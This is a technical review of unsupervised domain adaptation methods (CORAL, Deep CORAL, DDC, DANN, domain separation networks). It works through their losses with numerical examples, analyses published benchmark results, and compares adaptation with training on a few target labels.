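Deep CORAL grew out of a simpler method, CORAL (correlation alignment), which adapts features without retraining the network that produced them. *Correlation Alignment for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Sun, Feng and Saenko, 2016) motivates the method with a target domain of Western films, where most people wear hats, so features for "head" and "hat" tend to occur together. CORAL first rescales every feature to mean 0 and variance 1. It then removes the correlations among the source features, gives them the target's correlations, and trains a linear classifier on the result. For a few thousand images with 4,096 features each, the transformation takes less than a minute on a laptop.

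Deep CORAL turns the same comparison into a loss that can train the network itself. Let C_S and C_T be the covariance matrices of the source and target features, and d the number of features. Each matrix holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariances between pairs of features elsewhere. The loss is

CORAL loss = ‖C_S − C_T‖² / (4d²)

where ‖·‖² is the squared Frobenius norm, the sum of the squares of all the entries. Sun and Saenko applied it to fc8, so the 31 features are the network's scores for the 31 classes. They trained with a batch size of 128.

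Sun and Saenko set the weight of the CORAL loss so that it and the classification loss were about equal at the end of training. This rule needs no target labels, but they defend it only as a reasonable choice. The weights of fc8 started close to zero, so the scores were tiny and the CORAL loss was almost zero at first. Within a few hundred steps, the two losses were about the same size. When they trained without the CORAL loss, the distance between the covariances grew to more than 100 times its size with the loss.

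A network trained on the CORAL loss alone can reduce it to zero by mapping every image to the same point, which makes both covariance matrices zero but leaves the features useless for classification. DDC's penalty has the same trivial solution. The classification loss prevents this collapse by requiring source images of different classes to have different features.

Shrinking features, a milder form of collapse, are harder to rule out. Halving every feature divides the squared mean distance by 4 and the CORAL loss by 16, without changing how the domains overlap. In Deep CORAL, halving the class scores makes the predictions less confident, which usually raises the classification loss. In DDC, however, fc8 comes after the penalised layer, so doubling its weights can restore the original scores. A falling MMD during training is therefore weak evidence that the domains are getting closer, unless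 the developer also checks the scale of the features.

### What each statistic misses

Take two features, so that 4d² = 16, and consider three ways in which the domains might differ:

- **Shifted mean.** The source mean is (0, 0) and the target mean is (2, 0). Both covariance matrices are diag(1, 1), meaning that each feature has variance 1 and the two are uncorrelated.
- **Changed variance.** Both means are (0, 0), but the covariance matrices are diag(1, 1) and diag(4, 1). They differ by 3 in one entry, so the CORAL loss is 3² / 16 = 9/16.
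- **Changed shape.** The first feature is −1 or 1, equally often, in the source. In the target it is 0 three-quarters of the time and otherwise −2 or 2, equally often. Its mean is 0 and its variance 1 in both domains. The second feature is independent of the first and has the same distribution in both domains.

The last column gives MMD² with the kernel (1 + x·y)², which Sun, Feng and Saenko describe as similar to the CORAL objective.

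| Difference | Squared mean distance | CORAL loss | MMD², polynomial kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted mean | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| Changed variance | 0 | 9/16 | 9 |
| Changed shape | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The polynomial kernel detects the first two differences because expanding the square gives terms for both the features and their products. None of the three losses detects the changed shape. A Gaussian kernel with γ = 1, applied to the first feature alone, gives an MMD² of 0.47.

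Sun and Saenko call Deep CORAL more powerful than DDC because DDC aligns only means, but the first row is a counterexample. The original CORAL could safely ignore means because it first set them to zero in both domains. Deep CORAL has no such step, and computing a covariance subtracts the mean, so the loss doesn't change when all the features in one domain shift by a constant. If the features are class scores, such a shift can change predictions. For example, if two classes should have equal scores, adding 2 to one of them gives it a probability of 88% against the other.

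Some widely used CORAL code penalizes differences in both means and covariances. *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (2021) defines the penalty as the squared distance between the means plus the squared distance between the covariances. It notes that the code, adapted from the DomainBed benchmark library, differs in this respect from the original papers. *WILDS* (2020), which introduced the benchmark, describes CORAL the same way. With this version, the penalty is 4 for the shifted mean and 9 for the changed variance.

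The DomainBed version also omits the division by 4d², as *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* (2023) explains in describing its use of that version to predict medical emergencies in intensive care. With 31 features, 4d² is 3,844, so a weight tuned for one version can be far too large or too small for the other. A result labelled "CORAL" may come from either loss, so a reader needs to check which one was used before comparing the result with Sun and Saenko's.

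### Results on the Office images

Sun and Saenko tested Deep CORAL on all six shifts between the three Office domains, with five runs per shift. Every deep method in the table uses AlexNet or a close copy of it.

| Method | Average accuracy | Reported spread on each shift |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 70.1% | ±0.2 to 0.6 |
| DDC | 70.6% | ±0.3 to 0.8 |
| DAN, one layer only | 71.3% | ±0.4 to 0.6 |
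| Deep CORAL | 72.1% | ±0.1 to 0.6 |

Deep CORAL, the best method, gains two points over no adaptation, and DDC gains half a point. If the spreads are standard errors and the shifts are independent, each average is uncertain by about 0.2 points. In that case, Deep CORAL's gain is well above the variation between runs, while DDC's is close to it. The original CORAL, applied to features from a network fine-tuned on the source, averaged 70.4%, so most of Deep CORAL's small gain depends on training the network with the CORAL loss.

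Deep CORAL's lead over the other adaptation methods is less certain. The first three rows match Long and colleagues' results exactly, so the comparison is between networks trained by different groups with different settings. The DAN in the table is also a reduced version that aligns only fc8. The full DAN averaged 72.9% in Long and colleagues' experiments, higher than Deep CORAL. Using a single kernel at all three layers gave 71.5%, so the extra kernels and the extra layers both seem to help.

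The gains behind that average also varied widely between shifts. Deep CORAL gained 4.8 points from Amazon to webcam images and 3.0 from Amazon to the SLR camera, but only 0.2 and 0.3 in the two directions between the cameras, where the unadapted network already scored 95% or more.

DDC's advantage looked much larger in its own paper. Tzeng and colleagues reported 59.4% accuracy from Amazon to webcam images, against 52.2% for the best earlier result they listed, which used pretrained features without fine-tuning. Long and colleagues later compared DDC with an AlexNet fine-tuned on the source images, and DDC scored 61.8% to AlexNet's 61.6%. Their version of DDC used a Gaussian kernel and more source images, so this was not an exact replication, but most of the original improvement probably came from fine-tuning the network rather than from matching the means.

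A newer comparison favours adversarial training. Chaddad, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Simulations of Common Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Algorithms for Image Classification*, reran the methods on the same six shifts with a ResNet-50 and batches of 16. Deep CORAL averaged 79.9% accuracy, DAN 83.9% and DANN 85.0%, against a published 76.1% for the same network without adaptation. They don't report the spread between runs, so the one-point difference between DAN and DANN means little. Deep CORAL's deficit of four to five points is harder to dismiss, although it was trained with a lower learning rate than the other two. Small batches may have contributed, but its accuracy was within a point of the 80.8% that the paper quotes from earlier work.

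### Cost, stability and batch size compared with DANN

Matching statistics takes little computation, partly because the losses of DDC and Deep CORAL have no weights to train. A domain classifier like DANN's, with two hidden layers of 1,024 units, has about 1.3 million weights when it takes 256 features as input. The covariance matrices in Deep CORAL's loss grow with the square of the number of features, from 961 entries for 31 class scores to 4.2 million for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

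The larger advantage is stability, because the loss is a fixed formula and there is no opponent that changes during training. In the two-number model of DANN, the gap between the domains closed after about 16 steps and then reopened in the opposite direction. If the loss is the square of the gap, each step at the same learning rate shrinks the gap by a fifth. After 16 steps the gap is at 3% of its starting value and still shrinking. The gradient also grows with the gap, so it does not vanish when the domains are far apart. In a real network the classification loss still works against alignment, and Sun and Saenko found that the CORAL loss did not fall steadily during training.

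But without an adversary, the developer has to decide in advance which differences matter. A domain classifier can learn to use any difference that remains after the means and covariances match, such as the changed shape in the example above, but Deep CORAL can't do this however long it trains.

DDC and Deep CORAL also depend more directly on batch size. *Joint Domain Alignment and Discriminative Feature Learning for Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) points out that each step aligns only one batch of examples. Two batches differ by chance even when they come from the same distribution. With 256 features of variance 1 and 64 examples per domain, the squared distance between the batch means averages 8, even though the true distance is 0. Long and colleagues attribute some of DDC's lower accuracy to this bias. The network can reduce the bias by shrinking its features, which pushes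 it towards collapse. DAN's estimate does not have this bias because it never compares an example with itself.

Covariances are even harder to estimate from a small batch. For 31 independent, normally distributed features with variance 1, chance alone produces an average CORAL loss of 0.004 with 128 examples per domain and 0.034 with 16. A covariance matrix computed from 16 examples also has a rank of at most 15, so it shows no variation in at least 16 of the 31 directions. Small batches make DANN's gradients noisy too, but its domain classifier learns its weights over many batches and does not have to estimate the difference between the domains from scratch at every step.

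## How do domain separation networks split shared features from private ones?

DANN, DDC and Deep CORAL all train a single representation to look alike in both domains, with no separate place for features that differ, such as the clutter behind a photographed house number. Bousmalis and colleagues argue that this can contaminate the shared representation, because features that track the shape of a digit can also pick up noise correlated with it. Their domain separation network (DSN) adds a private set of features for each domain to hold domain-specific details, and penalises overlap between the private and shared features.

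DSN is based on the hypothesis that a network separates out the background better if it also has to model it. This isn't obvious, because DANN's loss doesn't require the features to retain the background, so training can already discard it.

### The parts and the losses

A DSN has these parts, plus a domain classifier if it aligns the shared features adversarially:

- The shared encoder E_c turns an image from either domain into a vector of shared features.
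- Two private encoders, one per domain and both written E_p here, turn the image into a vector of private features of the same length.
- The decoder D adds the two vectors and reconstructs the image from the sum, D(E_c(x) + E_p(x)).
- The classifier G predicts the label from the shared features alone, G(E_c(x)).

After training, the developer keeps only the shared encoder and the classifier, so a DSN takes no more compute to run than an unadapted network of the same design. Training takes more compute than it does for DANN, because the adversarial version of a DSN trains six networks rather than three.

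The total loss is

L = L_task + α L_recon + β L_difference + γ L_similarity

The task loss is the usual −log(probability of the correct class), summed over source images. The reconstruction loss covers both domains. If d is the list of pixel errors in an image with k pixels, the loss for that image is

(1/k) × (sum of d²) − (1/k²) × (sum of d)²

which is the variance of the errors. Bousmalis and colleagues call it scale-invariant and chose it so that the network wouldn't waste capacity on absolute colour and brightness. Applied to ordinary pixel values, however, the formula forgives a constant shift, not a change of scale. Take an image with pixels (0, 0, 1, 1). A reconstruction that is 0.5 too bright everywhere has a mean squared error of 0.25 but a loss of 0. One that halves the contrast, (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5), still has a loss of 0.0625. (The name comes from work on predicting depth, where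 the values were logarithms and adding a constant does mean rescaling.)

DSN aligns the shared features with a similarity loss based on the earlier methods. One version uses DANN's domain classifier and gradient reversal layer. Another uses the MMD with 19 Gaussian kernels, whose width parameters range from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁶. A third, described in the supplement, matches the uncentred second moments of the features, much as Deep CORAL matches covariances. All three losses are off for the first 10,000 training steps, which lets the classifier learn without interference from them. DANN's gradual schedule for λ has a similar effect.

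The difference loss is the new element:

L_difference = ‖H_cᵀ H_p‖² for the source + ‖H_cᵀ H_p‖² for the target

The matrices H_c and H_p hold the shared and private features, respectively, with one row per image, and ‖·‖² is again the sum of the squared entries.

### What the difference loss penalises

Each entry of H_cᵀ H_p multiplies one shared feature by one private feature and adds up the products over the batch. Suppose a batch has four images, with two features of each kind:

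| Image | Shared 1 | Shared 2 | Private 1 | Private 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| C | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| D | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Private 1 is a copy of shared 1, so the products of their values add up to 4. The other three sums are 0, so the loss for this domain is 4² = 16. Training would therefore push the private encoder away from copying shared 1.

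Private 2 adds nothing to the loss, but it is also redundant because it equals shared 1 times shared 2, so the shared features determine it exactly. The loss does not penalize this redundancy because it measures only linear relationships between one pair of features at a time. Orthogonality is therefore much weaker than independence, which would require the shared features to reveal nothing about the private ones.

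The published formula can also penalise unrelated features. Shared 2 and private 2 are independent. If both rise by 1 on every image, they stay independent, but their sum of products goes from 0 to 4. Subtracting each feature's mean before multiplying would prevent this. Tello Ayala, Perlis and colleagues (2026) do this in their version of DSN, in *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views*.

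Designers of later models know that orthogonality is a compromise. *Learning Invariant Modality Representation for Robust Multimodal Learning* (2026) uses it as an easily computed substitute for minimising mutual information, which measures how much one set of features reveals about another and is intractable to compute directly. *Adversarial Dependence Minimization* (2025) also penalises nonlinear dependence, but its penalty requires adversarial training, which risks the same instability as DANN.

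### The 2016 results

Bousmalis and colleagues assume that DSN should work when the domains differ mainly in low-level image statistics, such as noise, resolution, illumination and colour. High-level properties, including object types and poses, should have similar distributions in both domains.

They left out the Office images because those violate the assumption. The backpack class, for instance, has 92 Amazon product pictures but only 12 from the SLR camera, which show a handful of backpacks from several angles. Some of the pictures labelled as backpacks also contain a laptop. They add that some methods tested on Office start from a network trained on ImageNet, which in effect adds another source domain. These complaints about the data are fair, but leaving Office out means that DSN's original evidence comes entirely from tasks that suit it, with no direct comparison to the Office results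 for DDC and Deep CORAL.

The table gives target accuracy on the four main tasks, with each alignment loss used alone and then inside a DSN. Bousmalis and colleagues tuned every method on a small set of labelled target images.

| Source and target | MMD | DSN with MMD | DANN | DSN with DANN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 76.9% | 80.5% | 77.4% | 83.2% |
| Synthetic to photographed house numbers | 88.0% | 88.5% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
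| SVHN to MNIST | 71.1% | 72.2% | 70.7% | 82.7% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 91.1% | 92.6% | 92.9% | 93.1% |

DSN comes out ahead in all eight comparisons. Its gain over DANN is 12 points from SVHN to MNIST and nearly 6 on MNIST-M, but less than a point on the other two tasks. The smaller gains could be noise, since no spread between runs is reported. The DANN figures are also reruns. Against the accuracies Ganin and colleagues originally published, DSN's lead almost disappears on SVHN (91.2% against 91.1%) and falls to about nine points from SVHN to MNIST.

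Another task was to recognise 11 objects in real photographs and estimate their 3D pose after training on computer renderings against a black background. The source-only model identified 47.3% of the objects. Using the MMD alone raised accuracy to 72.4%, and adding private features raised it to 99.7%, the largest gain from separation in the paper. DANN already reached 99.9% without private features. Estimating pose was much harder. DSN with DANN had a mean error of 53 degrees, three degrees less than DANN alone, while a model trained on labelled target images had a mean error of 6.5 degrees.

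To see which losses mattered, Bousmalis and colleagues removed the difference loss from the adversarial version and separately replaced the reconstruction loss with ordinary mean squared error.

| Source and target | Full DSN | No difference loss | Ordinary squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 83.2% | 80.3% | 80.4% |
| Synthetic to photographed house numbers | 91.2% | 89.2% | 89.0% |
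| SVHN to MNIST | 82.8% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 93.0% | 91.9% | 92.1% |

Removing the difference loss lowers accuracy by one to three points. On the house numbers and traffic signs, this leaves DSN about a point below plain DANN, so the extra networks reduce accuracy there unless something keeps their features apart. From SVHN to MNIST, DSN still beats DANN by ten points without the difference loss, so orthogonality can't explain most of that gain. The gain may come from having to reconstruct the images, but the ablation can't show whether this is so, because it has no version that reconstructs images from shared features alone.

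### Separation in speech recognition

*Unsupervised Adaptation with Domain Separation Networks for Robust Speech Recognition* (Meng, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a DSN to adapt a speech recogniser from clean recordings to speech in buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and street junctions. Its network has seven hidden layers and classifies speech into 3,012 small units of sound. The method concatenates the shared and private features before passing them to the decoder, instead of adding them together.

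On real noisy speech, the unadapted recogniser got 29.4% of words wrong. Gradient reversal alone reduced this to 27.2% and DSN to 24.2%, which Meng and colleagues report as an 11% relative improvement over gradient reversal. But gradient reversal aligned the fourth layer and DSN the seventh. When both aligned the fourth layer, DSN's best error rate was 25.8%, a relative improvement of only about 5%.

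Even that comparison gives DSN an advantage. Meng and colleagues tried nine weights for its reversed gradient and picked the best on the same development data they used to report the results. They show no such search for plain gradient reversal. At the fourth layer, DSN's error rate ranged from 25.8% to 27.7% depending on the weight, so with a poorly chosen weight it did worse than plain gradient reversal.

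### Alternatives to the orthogonality constraint

In *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018), Bousmalis joined Gholami, Sahu and colleagues in criticizing his own earlier method. They argue that the orthogonality constraint may be too weak to remove redundancy. Because the constraint compares shared with private features only inside each domain, the two private encoders can also end up learning the same thing. (They describe the constraint as a squared distance between the shared and private vectors, which is not the loss in the DSN paper, but the criticism applies to the actual loss too.) They also object that every additional domain needs its own private encoder and enough data to train it.

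They replaced the constraint with a term that training tries to make large:

I(domain; private features) − I(domain; shared features)

where I is mutual information. In practice, one private encoder serves all domains, and a domain classifier examines both sets of features. The private encoder learns to make the domain easy to identify, and the shared encoder learns to make it hard. *Exploring Accurate and Transparent Domain Adaptation in Predictive Healthcare* (2026) describes a similar design for health records, in which a residual component has to predict the domain while the rest of the representation is aligned. It presents its information-theoretic argument as an intuition, since the inequalities are not tight without further assumptions.

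Gholami and colleagues tested their method on the twelve source-target pairs among four digit datasets. It averaged 75.2% when trained on all the target domains at once, compared with 72.4% for DSN. When trained on one target at a time, as DSN was, it averaged 71.1% and beat DSN on only four pairs. The advantage therefore seems to come from the additional target data, and the experiment gives little reason to think the new term separates features better than orthogonality does.

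In their ablation, removing the private encoder lowered performance by about 2 points on average, while removing the domain classifier's term lowered it by about 22. Most of the improvement therefore came from alignment, with a small addition from separation.

A stronger independence constraint would not fully solve the problem either. Koukuntla, Kaminsky and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised discovery of the shared and private geometry in multi-view data*, point out that two sets of features can be independent and still contain the wrong information. Suppose the private information consists of background colour and camera noise, which are unrelated. A network could put the colour in the shared features and the noise in the private ones, and the two sets would still pass any test of independence. In DSN, the similarity loss should penalize this error if the distribution of colours differs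 between domains, but not if it is the same.

Koukuntla and colleagues avoid the mistake by reconstructing each recording from its own private features and its partner's shared features, so information specific to one recording cannot pass through the shared features. They also train networks to predict each recording from its partner's private features, and penalise the private encoders when the predictions vary with those features. The method requires paired data, such as simultaneous recordings from two brain regions. Unsupervised domain adaptation usually lacks such pairs. For example, a given synthetic digit usually has no corresponding photograph.

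Pairing also makes other constraints possible. *EviDep* (2026), which estimates depression from video and sound, also penalises overlap between the two private representations, which DSN does not. Even with pairs, recovering the true factors requires strong assumptions. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) reviews a recovery guarantee by Lyu and colleagues. It requires the common and private factors to be all independent, the mapping from factors to data to be smooth and invertible, and the number of factors of each kind to be known. If the number is unknown, common factors can end up in the private features.

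### What the private encoders capture

To test a DSN against a known answer, Tello Ayala and colleagues generated pairs of images in which four random numbers set the strength of four textures. The label depended on three of these numbers, through the rule A + F1 × F2 > 0, and not on the fourth, S. They trained the DSN with the MMD, using one image of each pair as labelled source data and the other as unlabelled target data. Then they measured how much of each number's variance a linear model could recover from the source image's features.

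| Number | Correlation between paired images | Recovered from shared features | Recovered from private features |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 1.00 | 0.015 | 0.402 |
| A | 0.95 | 0.915 | 0.068 |
| F1 | 0.30 | 0.625 | 0.315 |
| F2 | 0.30 | 0.591 | 0.157 |

S was identical in both images, yet almost all the information the network retained about it was in the private features. F1 and F2 were only weakly related across the pair, but the shared features held most of the network's information about them. The MMD loss compares distributions, and all four numbers had the same distribution in both domains, so any of them could be in the shared features without penalty. The classification loss required A, F1 and F2 to be there, and no loss required S, so the split in this test depended on whether a number was useful for predicting the label.

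That may not harm accuracy, since it keeps an irrelevant factor away from the classifier. But it undermines the claim that the private features show what is unique to a domain, which Bousmalis and colleagues presented as an advantage of DSN. Their evidence was a set of images decoded from either the shared or the private features alone. These images separated digit from background clearly on MNIST-M, where the target images are a direct transformation of the source, and less clearly on the other tasks.

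The test also supports the complaint about redundancy. If the shared and private features were uncorrelated, together they would explain 0.94 of F1, the sum of the shares each explains alone. The combined features explained only 0.683, so most of the information about F1 in the private features was already in the shared ones. The difference loss had a weight of just 0.1, and a larger weight might have reduced the overlap.

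Tran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Accessible*, varied that weight in a related network for classifying skin lesions. The network has a lesion branch for the diagnosis and a context branch, with an orthogonality penalty between them. It uses adversarial training to align dermatoscope images with smartphone photographs. Tran trained 13 versions with penalty weights of 0, 1 and 5, then tested how well new classifiers could identify the domain from the lesion features. The score was the probability that a classifier ranks a random image from one domain above a random image from the other, so chance is 0.5. A logistic regression scored 0.72, 0.74 and 0.75 at the three weights, and a random forest scored about 0.8 at all of them. The penalty did not measurably reduce the domain information in the lesion features, although 13 networks are too few to rule out a modest effect.

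The orthogonality penalty did help in a model of recordings from several brain regions. *Coupled Transformer Autoencoder for Disentangling Multi-Region Neural Latent Dynamics* reports a 2025 ablation in which removing the penalty made the shared and private features overlap and lowered decoding accuracy from the shared features. Accuracy from the private features barely changed. The penalty may have been more useful in this model because it aligns recordings of the same underlying activity, whereas the skin-lesion network had only two unpaired collections of images.

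## Can adaptation beat training on the target data alone?

The answer depends mostly on how many target labels there are. With none, a developer can't train a target-only model, and the accuracy published for such a model serves only as a ceiling for judging adaptation methods. With a few dozen or a few hundred labels, a target-only model is a viable alternative, and the developer has to decide whether the source data are still worth using.

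### How far label-free adaptation falls short

The table compares the adversarial version of DSN with the baselines that Bousmalis and colleagues measured. The last column gives the gap closed by DANN, calculated from the accuracies in the later DANN paper, except for the pose figure, which comes from the rerun of DANN in the DSN paper.

| Source and target | Source-only | DSN | Target-only | Gap closed, DSN | Gap closed, DANN |
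|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic to photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 91.2% | 92.4% | 79% | 80% |
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 56.6% | 83.2% | 98.7% | 63% | 56% |
| SVHN to MNIST | 59.2% | 82.7% | 99.5% | 58% | 43% |
| Synthetic to real traffic signs | 85.1% | 93.1% | 99.8% | 54% | 46% |
| Rendered to photographed objects, pose error | 89.2° | 53.3° | 6.5° | 43% | 39% |

(The DANN paper prints 52.9% for MNIST-M, but its own accuracies of 52.25%, 76.66% and 95.96% give 55.8%.)

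DSN performed worse than the target-only model in every row, although both scored 100% at naming the 11 objects in the last task. Otherwise, DSN came closest on the house numbers, where the source images were made to imitate the target images.

An adapted model can close much of the accuracy gap to a target-only model and still make many times more errors. DSN misclassified 6.9% of the traffic signs, about 35 times the target-only model's 0.2%. The ratio is about the same for adaptation from SVHN to MNIST.

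The DSN results also depended on some target labels. In each digit task, Bousmalis and colleagues used 1,000 labelled target images to choose the settings, but they did not report the accuracy of a network trained on those images. Such a network would probably have beaten DSN's 82.7% on MNIST, since ordinary convolutional networks usually exceed 90% with that many labels. They concede that anyone who has target labels should arguably train on them. Their counterexample is a set of photographs in which printed barcodes reveal each object's pose. A network trained on those photographs might learn to read the barcodes, so the photographs are safe only for checking a model.

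In some fields, target labels cannot be obtained. *Domain Adaptation in Structural Health Monitoring of Civil Infrastructure* (Zhang and Liang, 2025) reviews 68 studies that look for damage in bridges and buildings from vibration measurements. Structures rarely fail in a way that anyone can measure or repeat, so most recordings come from healthy ones. A developer can still train an anomaly detector on data from the target structure alone, but such detectors usually give little indication of what is damaged or where.

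Wang, Li and Shi (2026), in *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets*, address the same problem with machine bearings. They had recordings of the source bearing running until it broke, but only recordings of normal running from the target, a different type of bearing. They combine DANN's adversarial loss with an MMD penalty and a term that trains the classifier to label the target's recordings as normal. On the one pair of bearings they tested, this method had a higher average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) than four other transfer methods. The normal recordings let them bound the rate of false alarms on the data used for adaptation, but they could not bound the rate of missed faults without examples of faults in the target.

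### Few accurate labels against many biased ones

When some target labels are available, the developer can train on them, on the source labels, or on a mixture. Target labels are unbiased but few, so a model trained on them depends heavily on which examples were sampled. Source labels are plentiful, but they come from a different distribution, and adding more of them cannot remove the resulting bias.

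Suppose the task is to estimate the target average. Each target measurement has variance 1, and the source average, known exactly, differs from the true target average by 0.1. The mean of 100 target measurements has an expected squared error of 1/100 = 0.01, and the source average has the same error, 0.1² = 0.01. Averaging the two estimates halves the error to 0.005. With 10,000 target measurements, the error of the target mean falls to 0.0001. The best mixture gives the source a weight of about 1% and reduces the error by only about 1%. Finding that mixture requires knowing the source's bias, which takes target labels to measure.

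For classifiers, let m_T and m_S be the numbers of target and source labels. Training minimises

α × (training error on target) + (1 − α) × (training error on source)

where the weight α lies between 0 and 1. *Learning Bounds for Domain Adaptation* bounds the target error that results from this kind of training, and the 2010 paper that proved the bound with the joint error λ also has a version for mixtures. Without its constants and logarithms, it says that

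target error ≤ lowest target error in H + 2√d × √(α²/m_T + (1 − α)²/m_S) + 2(1 − α)A

Here d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the classifiers in H are, and A is half the divergence between the domains plus λ. The term with the square roots accounts for the error from learning from a limited sample, and the last term for the error from the source's bias.

This gives the point at which source data stop helping:

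1. Start with the target data alone, so α = 1.
2. Move a small share s of the weight to the source. The sampling term falls by about 2s√(d/m_T), and the bias term rises by 2sA.
3. The move lowers the bound only if √(d/m_T) is larger than A, which means that m_T is smaller than d/A².

For a linear classifier of product reviews with 1,600 word features, d is 1,601. The 2010 paper sets A to 0.715 to resemble its data, so the threshold is 1,601 / 0.715², or about 3,130 target labels. Above that threshold, the bound is lowest when training ignores the source data, however much there is. Below it, the best weight for the target data rises gradually with the number of target labels. If there are 10,000 source labels, 1,000 target labels make up 9% of the data and should get 27% of the weight, while 2,500 make up 20% and should get 73%.

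The paper's formula gives some weight to even a handful of source labels whenever there are fewer than d/A² target labels. This contradicts the paper's claim that there is a second threshold, below which a source sample is too small to be worth using.

Restoring the constants and logarithms would raise the figure of 3,130 roughly a hundredfold, so it is not a forecast. The sharp cutoff also comes from the bound, which adds the bias directly. In the averaging example, where the bias is squared, the value of the source data shrinks but never reaches zero.

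The paper's experiments support the general pattern, though. With clothing reviews as the target, source reviews of more distant products gave higher errors, and the best α rose with the number of target labels. With enough target labels, training on them alone worked best.

Alignment can raise this threshold by reducing A. Halving A would quadruple the threshold to about 12,500 labels, so source data would remain useful with more target labels, unless alignment also raised λ.

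### Early tests with a few labels

Tzeng and colleagues also trained DDC with three labelled Webcam images for each of the 31 classes, or 93 in all. Its accuracy from Amazon to Webcam rose from 59.4% without target labels to 84.1% with them. Most of that improvement didn't depend on alignment. The earlier classifier, which uses fixed pretrained features and no alignment, rose from 52.2% to 80.7% when it also learned from target labels. The target labels therefore added 24.7 to 28.5 points, while DDC's lead with them was only 3.4 points, part of which probably came from fine-tuning.

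The comparison does not include a classifier trained only on the 93 Webcam images, so it cannot show whether the Amazon images helped once the developer had target labels.

The DANN papers include a target-only control on traffic signs. The earlier paper added 1,280 labelled real signs to the labelled synthetic ones. The later paper added 430 labelled real signs, ten per class, and about 31,000 unlabelled real photographs. In both papers, adversarial training on all the available data gave a lower error than training on the real labels alone.

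This is direct evidence that adaptation can beat a target-only model when labels are scarce. However, it comes from a single task, and both papers present it as a graph and leave a thorough test to future work. The target-only model was also a weak baseline, since ten images per class is very little data for training a network from scratch.

### Shifts that a few labels can correct

*Rural Readiness* (2026) proves that in the worst case, where an adversary chooses the domains, labelled target examples do not in general substantially reduce the number of source examples a learner needs, unless there are enough of them to learn the task from the target alone. For a few target labels to make source data more useful, the shift must have some structure that the learner can exploit.

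Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, analyse one such structure. Their models are linear, with d input features, and the domains differ in only r directions. Source data and unlabelled target data determine most of the model. The target labels then have to correct only the part that the shift affected:

1. Train a model without target labels, for instance by restricting it to directions in which the two domains have the same covariance.
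2. Use the unlabelled data to work out the few directions in which this model could be wrong.
3. Fit the correction in those directions to the labelled target examples.

With n target labels and plenty of other data, the excess error is proportional to r/n. For ordinary target-only regression, it is proportional to d/n. If d is 100 and r is 5, 100 target labels should be about as useful as 2,000 are to a target-only model. In a simulation of this case, the source-only model had an excess error of 53.6 and the aligned model had 24.9. Fine-tuning the aligned model on 100 target labels reduced its excess error to 0.28, close to the 0.17 of a target-only model with 2,000 labels.

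The target-only model trained on the same 100 labels had an excess error of over 1,000, but the comparison is unfair. The model uses ordinary least squares with as many examples as features, so it fits every label exactly, including the noise. A regularised regression would have done far better.

When the shift in the same simulations instead changed how some of the input features depend on one another, alignment was the wrong correction and raised the excess error from 1.82 for the source-only model to 21.5. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 1.12 for the aligned model and 0.075 for the source-only model. A developer usually doesn't know the type of shift in advance, so Ha and Chen fine-tune several starting models and pick the best one on a separate set of labelled target examples. The number of labels needed for this choice grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

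They also tested the method on real measurements. One task used a "light tunnel", a device that shines coloured light through polarisers onto sensors, and was to infer the red light's setting from ten other readings. The other tasks were to predict the moisture of corn and the dry matter of mangoes from infrared spectra. The table gives mean squared errors (lower is better), with the number of target training labels in brackets.

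| Shift | Source-only | Aligned, no target labels | Target-only, few labels | Fine-tuned, few labels | Target-only, many labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light tunnel, weak change | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.054 (40) | 0.046 (40) | 0.041 (4,000) |
| Light tunnel, strong change | 0.281 | 0.181 | 0.066 (40) | 0.057 (40) | 0.050 (4,000) |
| Corn, new instrument | 0.079 | 0.039 | 0.036 (24) | 0.020 (24) | 0.020 (56) |
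| Mango, new variety | 1.208 | 1.689 | 0.652 (60) | 0.642 (60) | 0.535 (993) |
| Mango, unripe to ripe | 1.821 | 1.929 | 2.062 (60) | 1.505 (60) | 1.256 (693) |

The main comparison has nine such tasks. The aligned model without target labels beat the few-label target-only model on only one of them, while the fine-tuned model beat the target-only model on all nine. In these tests, training on 24 to 60 target labels usually worked better than alignment without target labels, and combining the labels with source data worked better still.

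The fine-tuned model's advantage is probably smaller than it looks, because it used additional labels to choose its settings and starting point. The mango experiment used 120 labels for this, twice as many as the 60 used for training. A target-only model trained on all 180 might have won where the margin was narrow, such as 0.642 against 0.652. All these models are also linear, and Ha and Chen leave the extension to nonlinear relationships open.

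### What a target label is worth

*Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (Zhang and Yao, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of alignment with labelling. Its models use measured properties of the sound to predict how arousing listeners will find a piece of audio. A model loses about a fifth of its performance when it moves to a new collection of the same kind, such as from one set of music to another. Zhang and Yao measured how much of this gap each remedy closed, taking a model trained on the new collection as the ceiling.

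| Remedy | Gap closed |
|---|---|
| Subspace alignment, no target labels | −5% |
| CORAL towards an unrelated collection | 14% |
| CORAL towards the target | 22% |
| 10 target labels | 20% |
| 25 target labels | 34% |
| 50 target labels | 50% |
| 100 target labels | 64% |
| 200 target labels | 69% |

CORAL, the best of the four alignment variants tested, helped about as much as ten labels. Aligning the source with an unrelated third collection gave nearly two-thirds of the same benefit, so CORAL's full gain can't be credited to adaptation to the target. Few adaptation studies include this control, and without it, a general effect of rescaling the features can be mistaken for adaptation. The result applies to the original CORAL on fixed features, and a deep network trained to align its features might do better.

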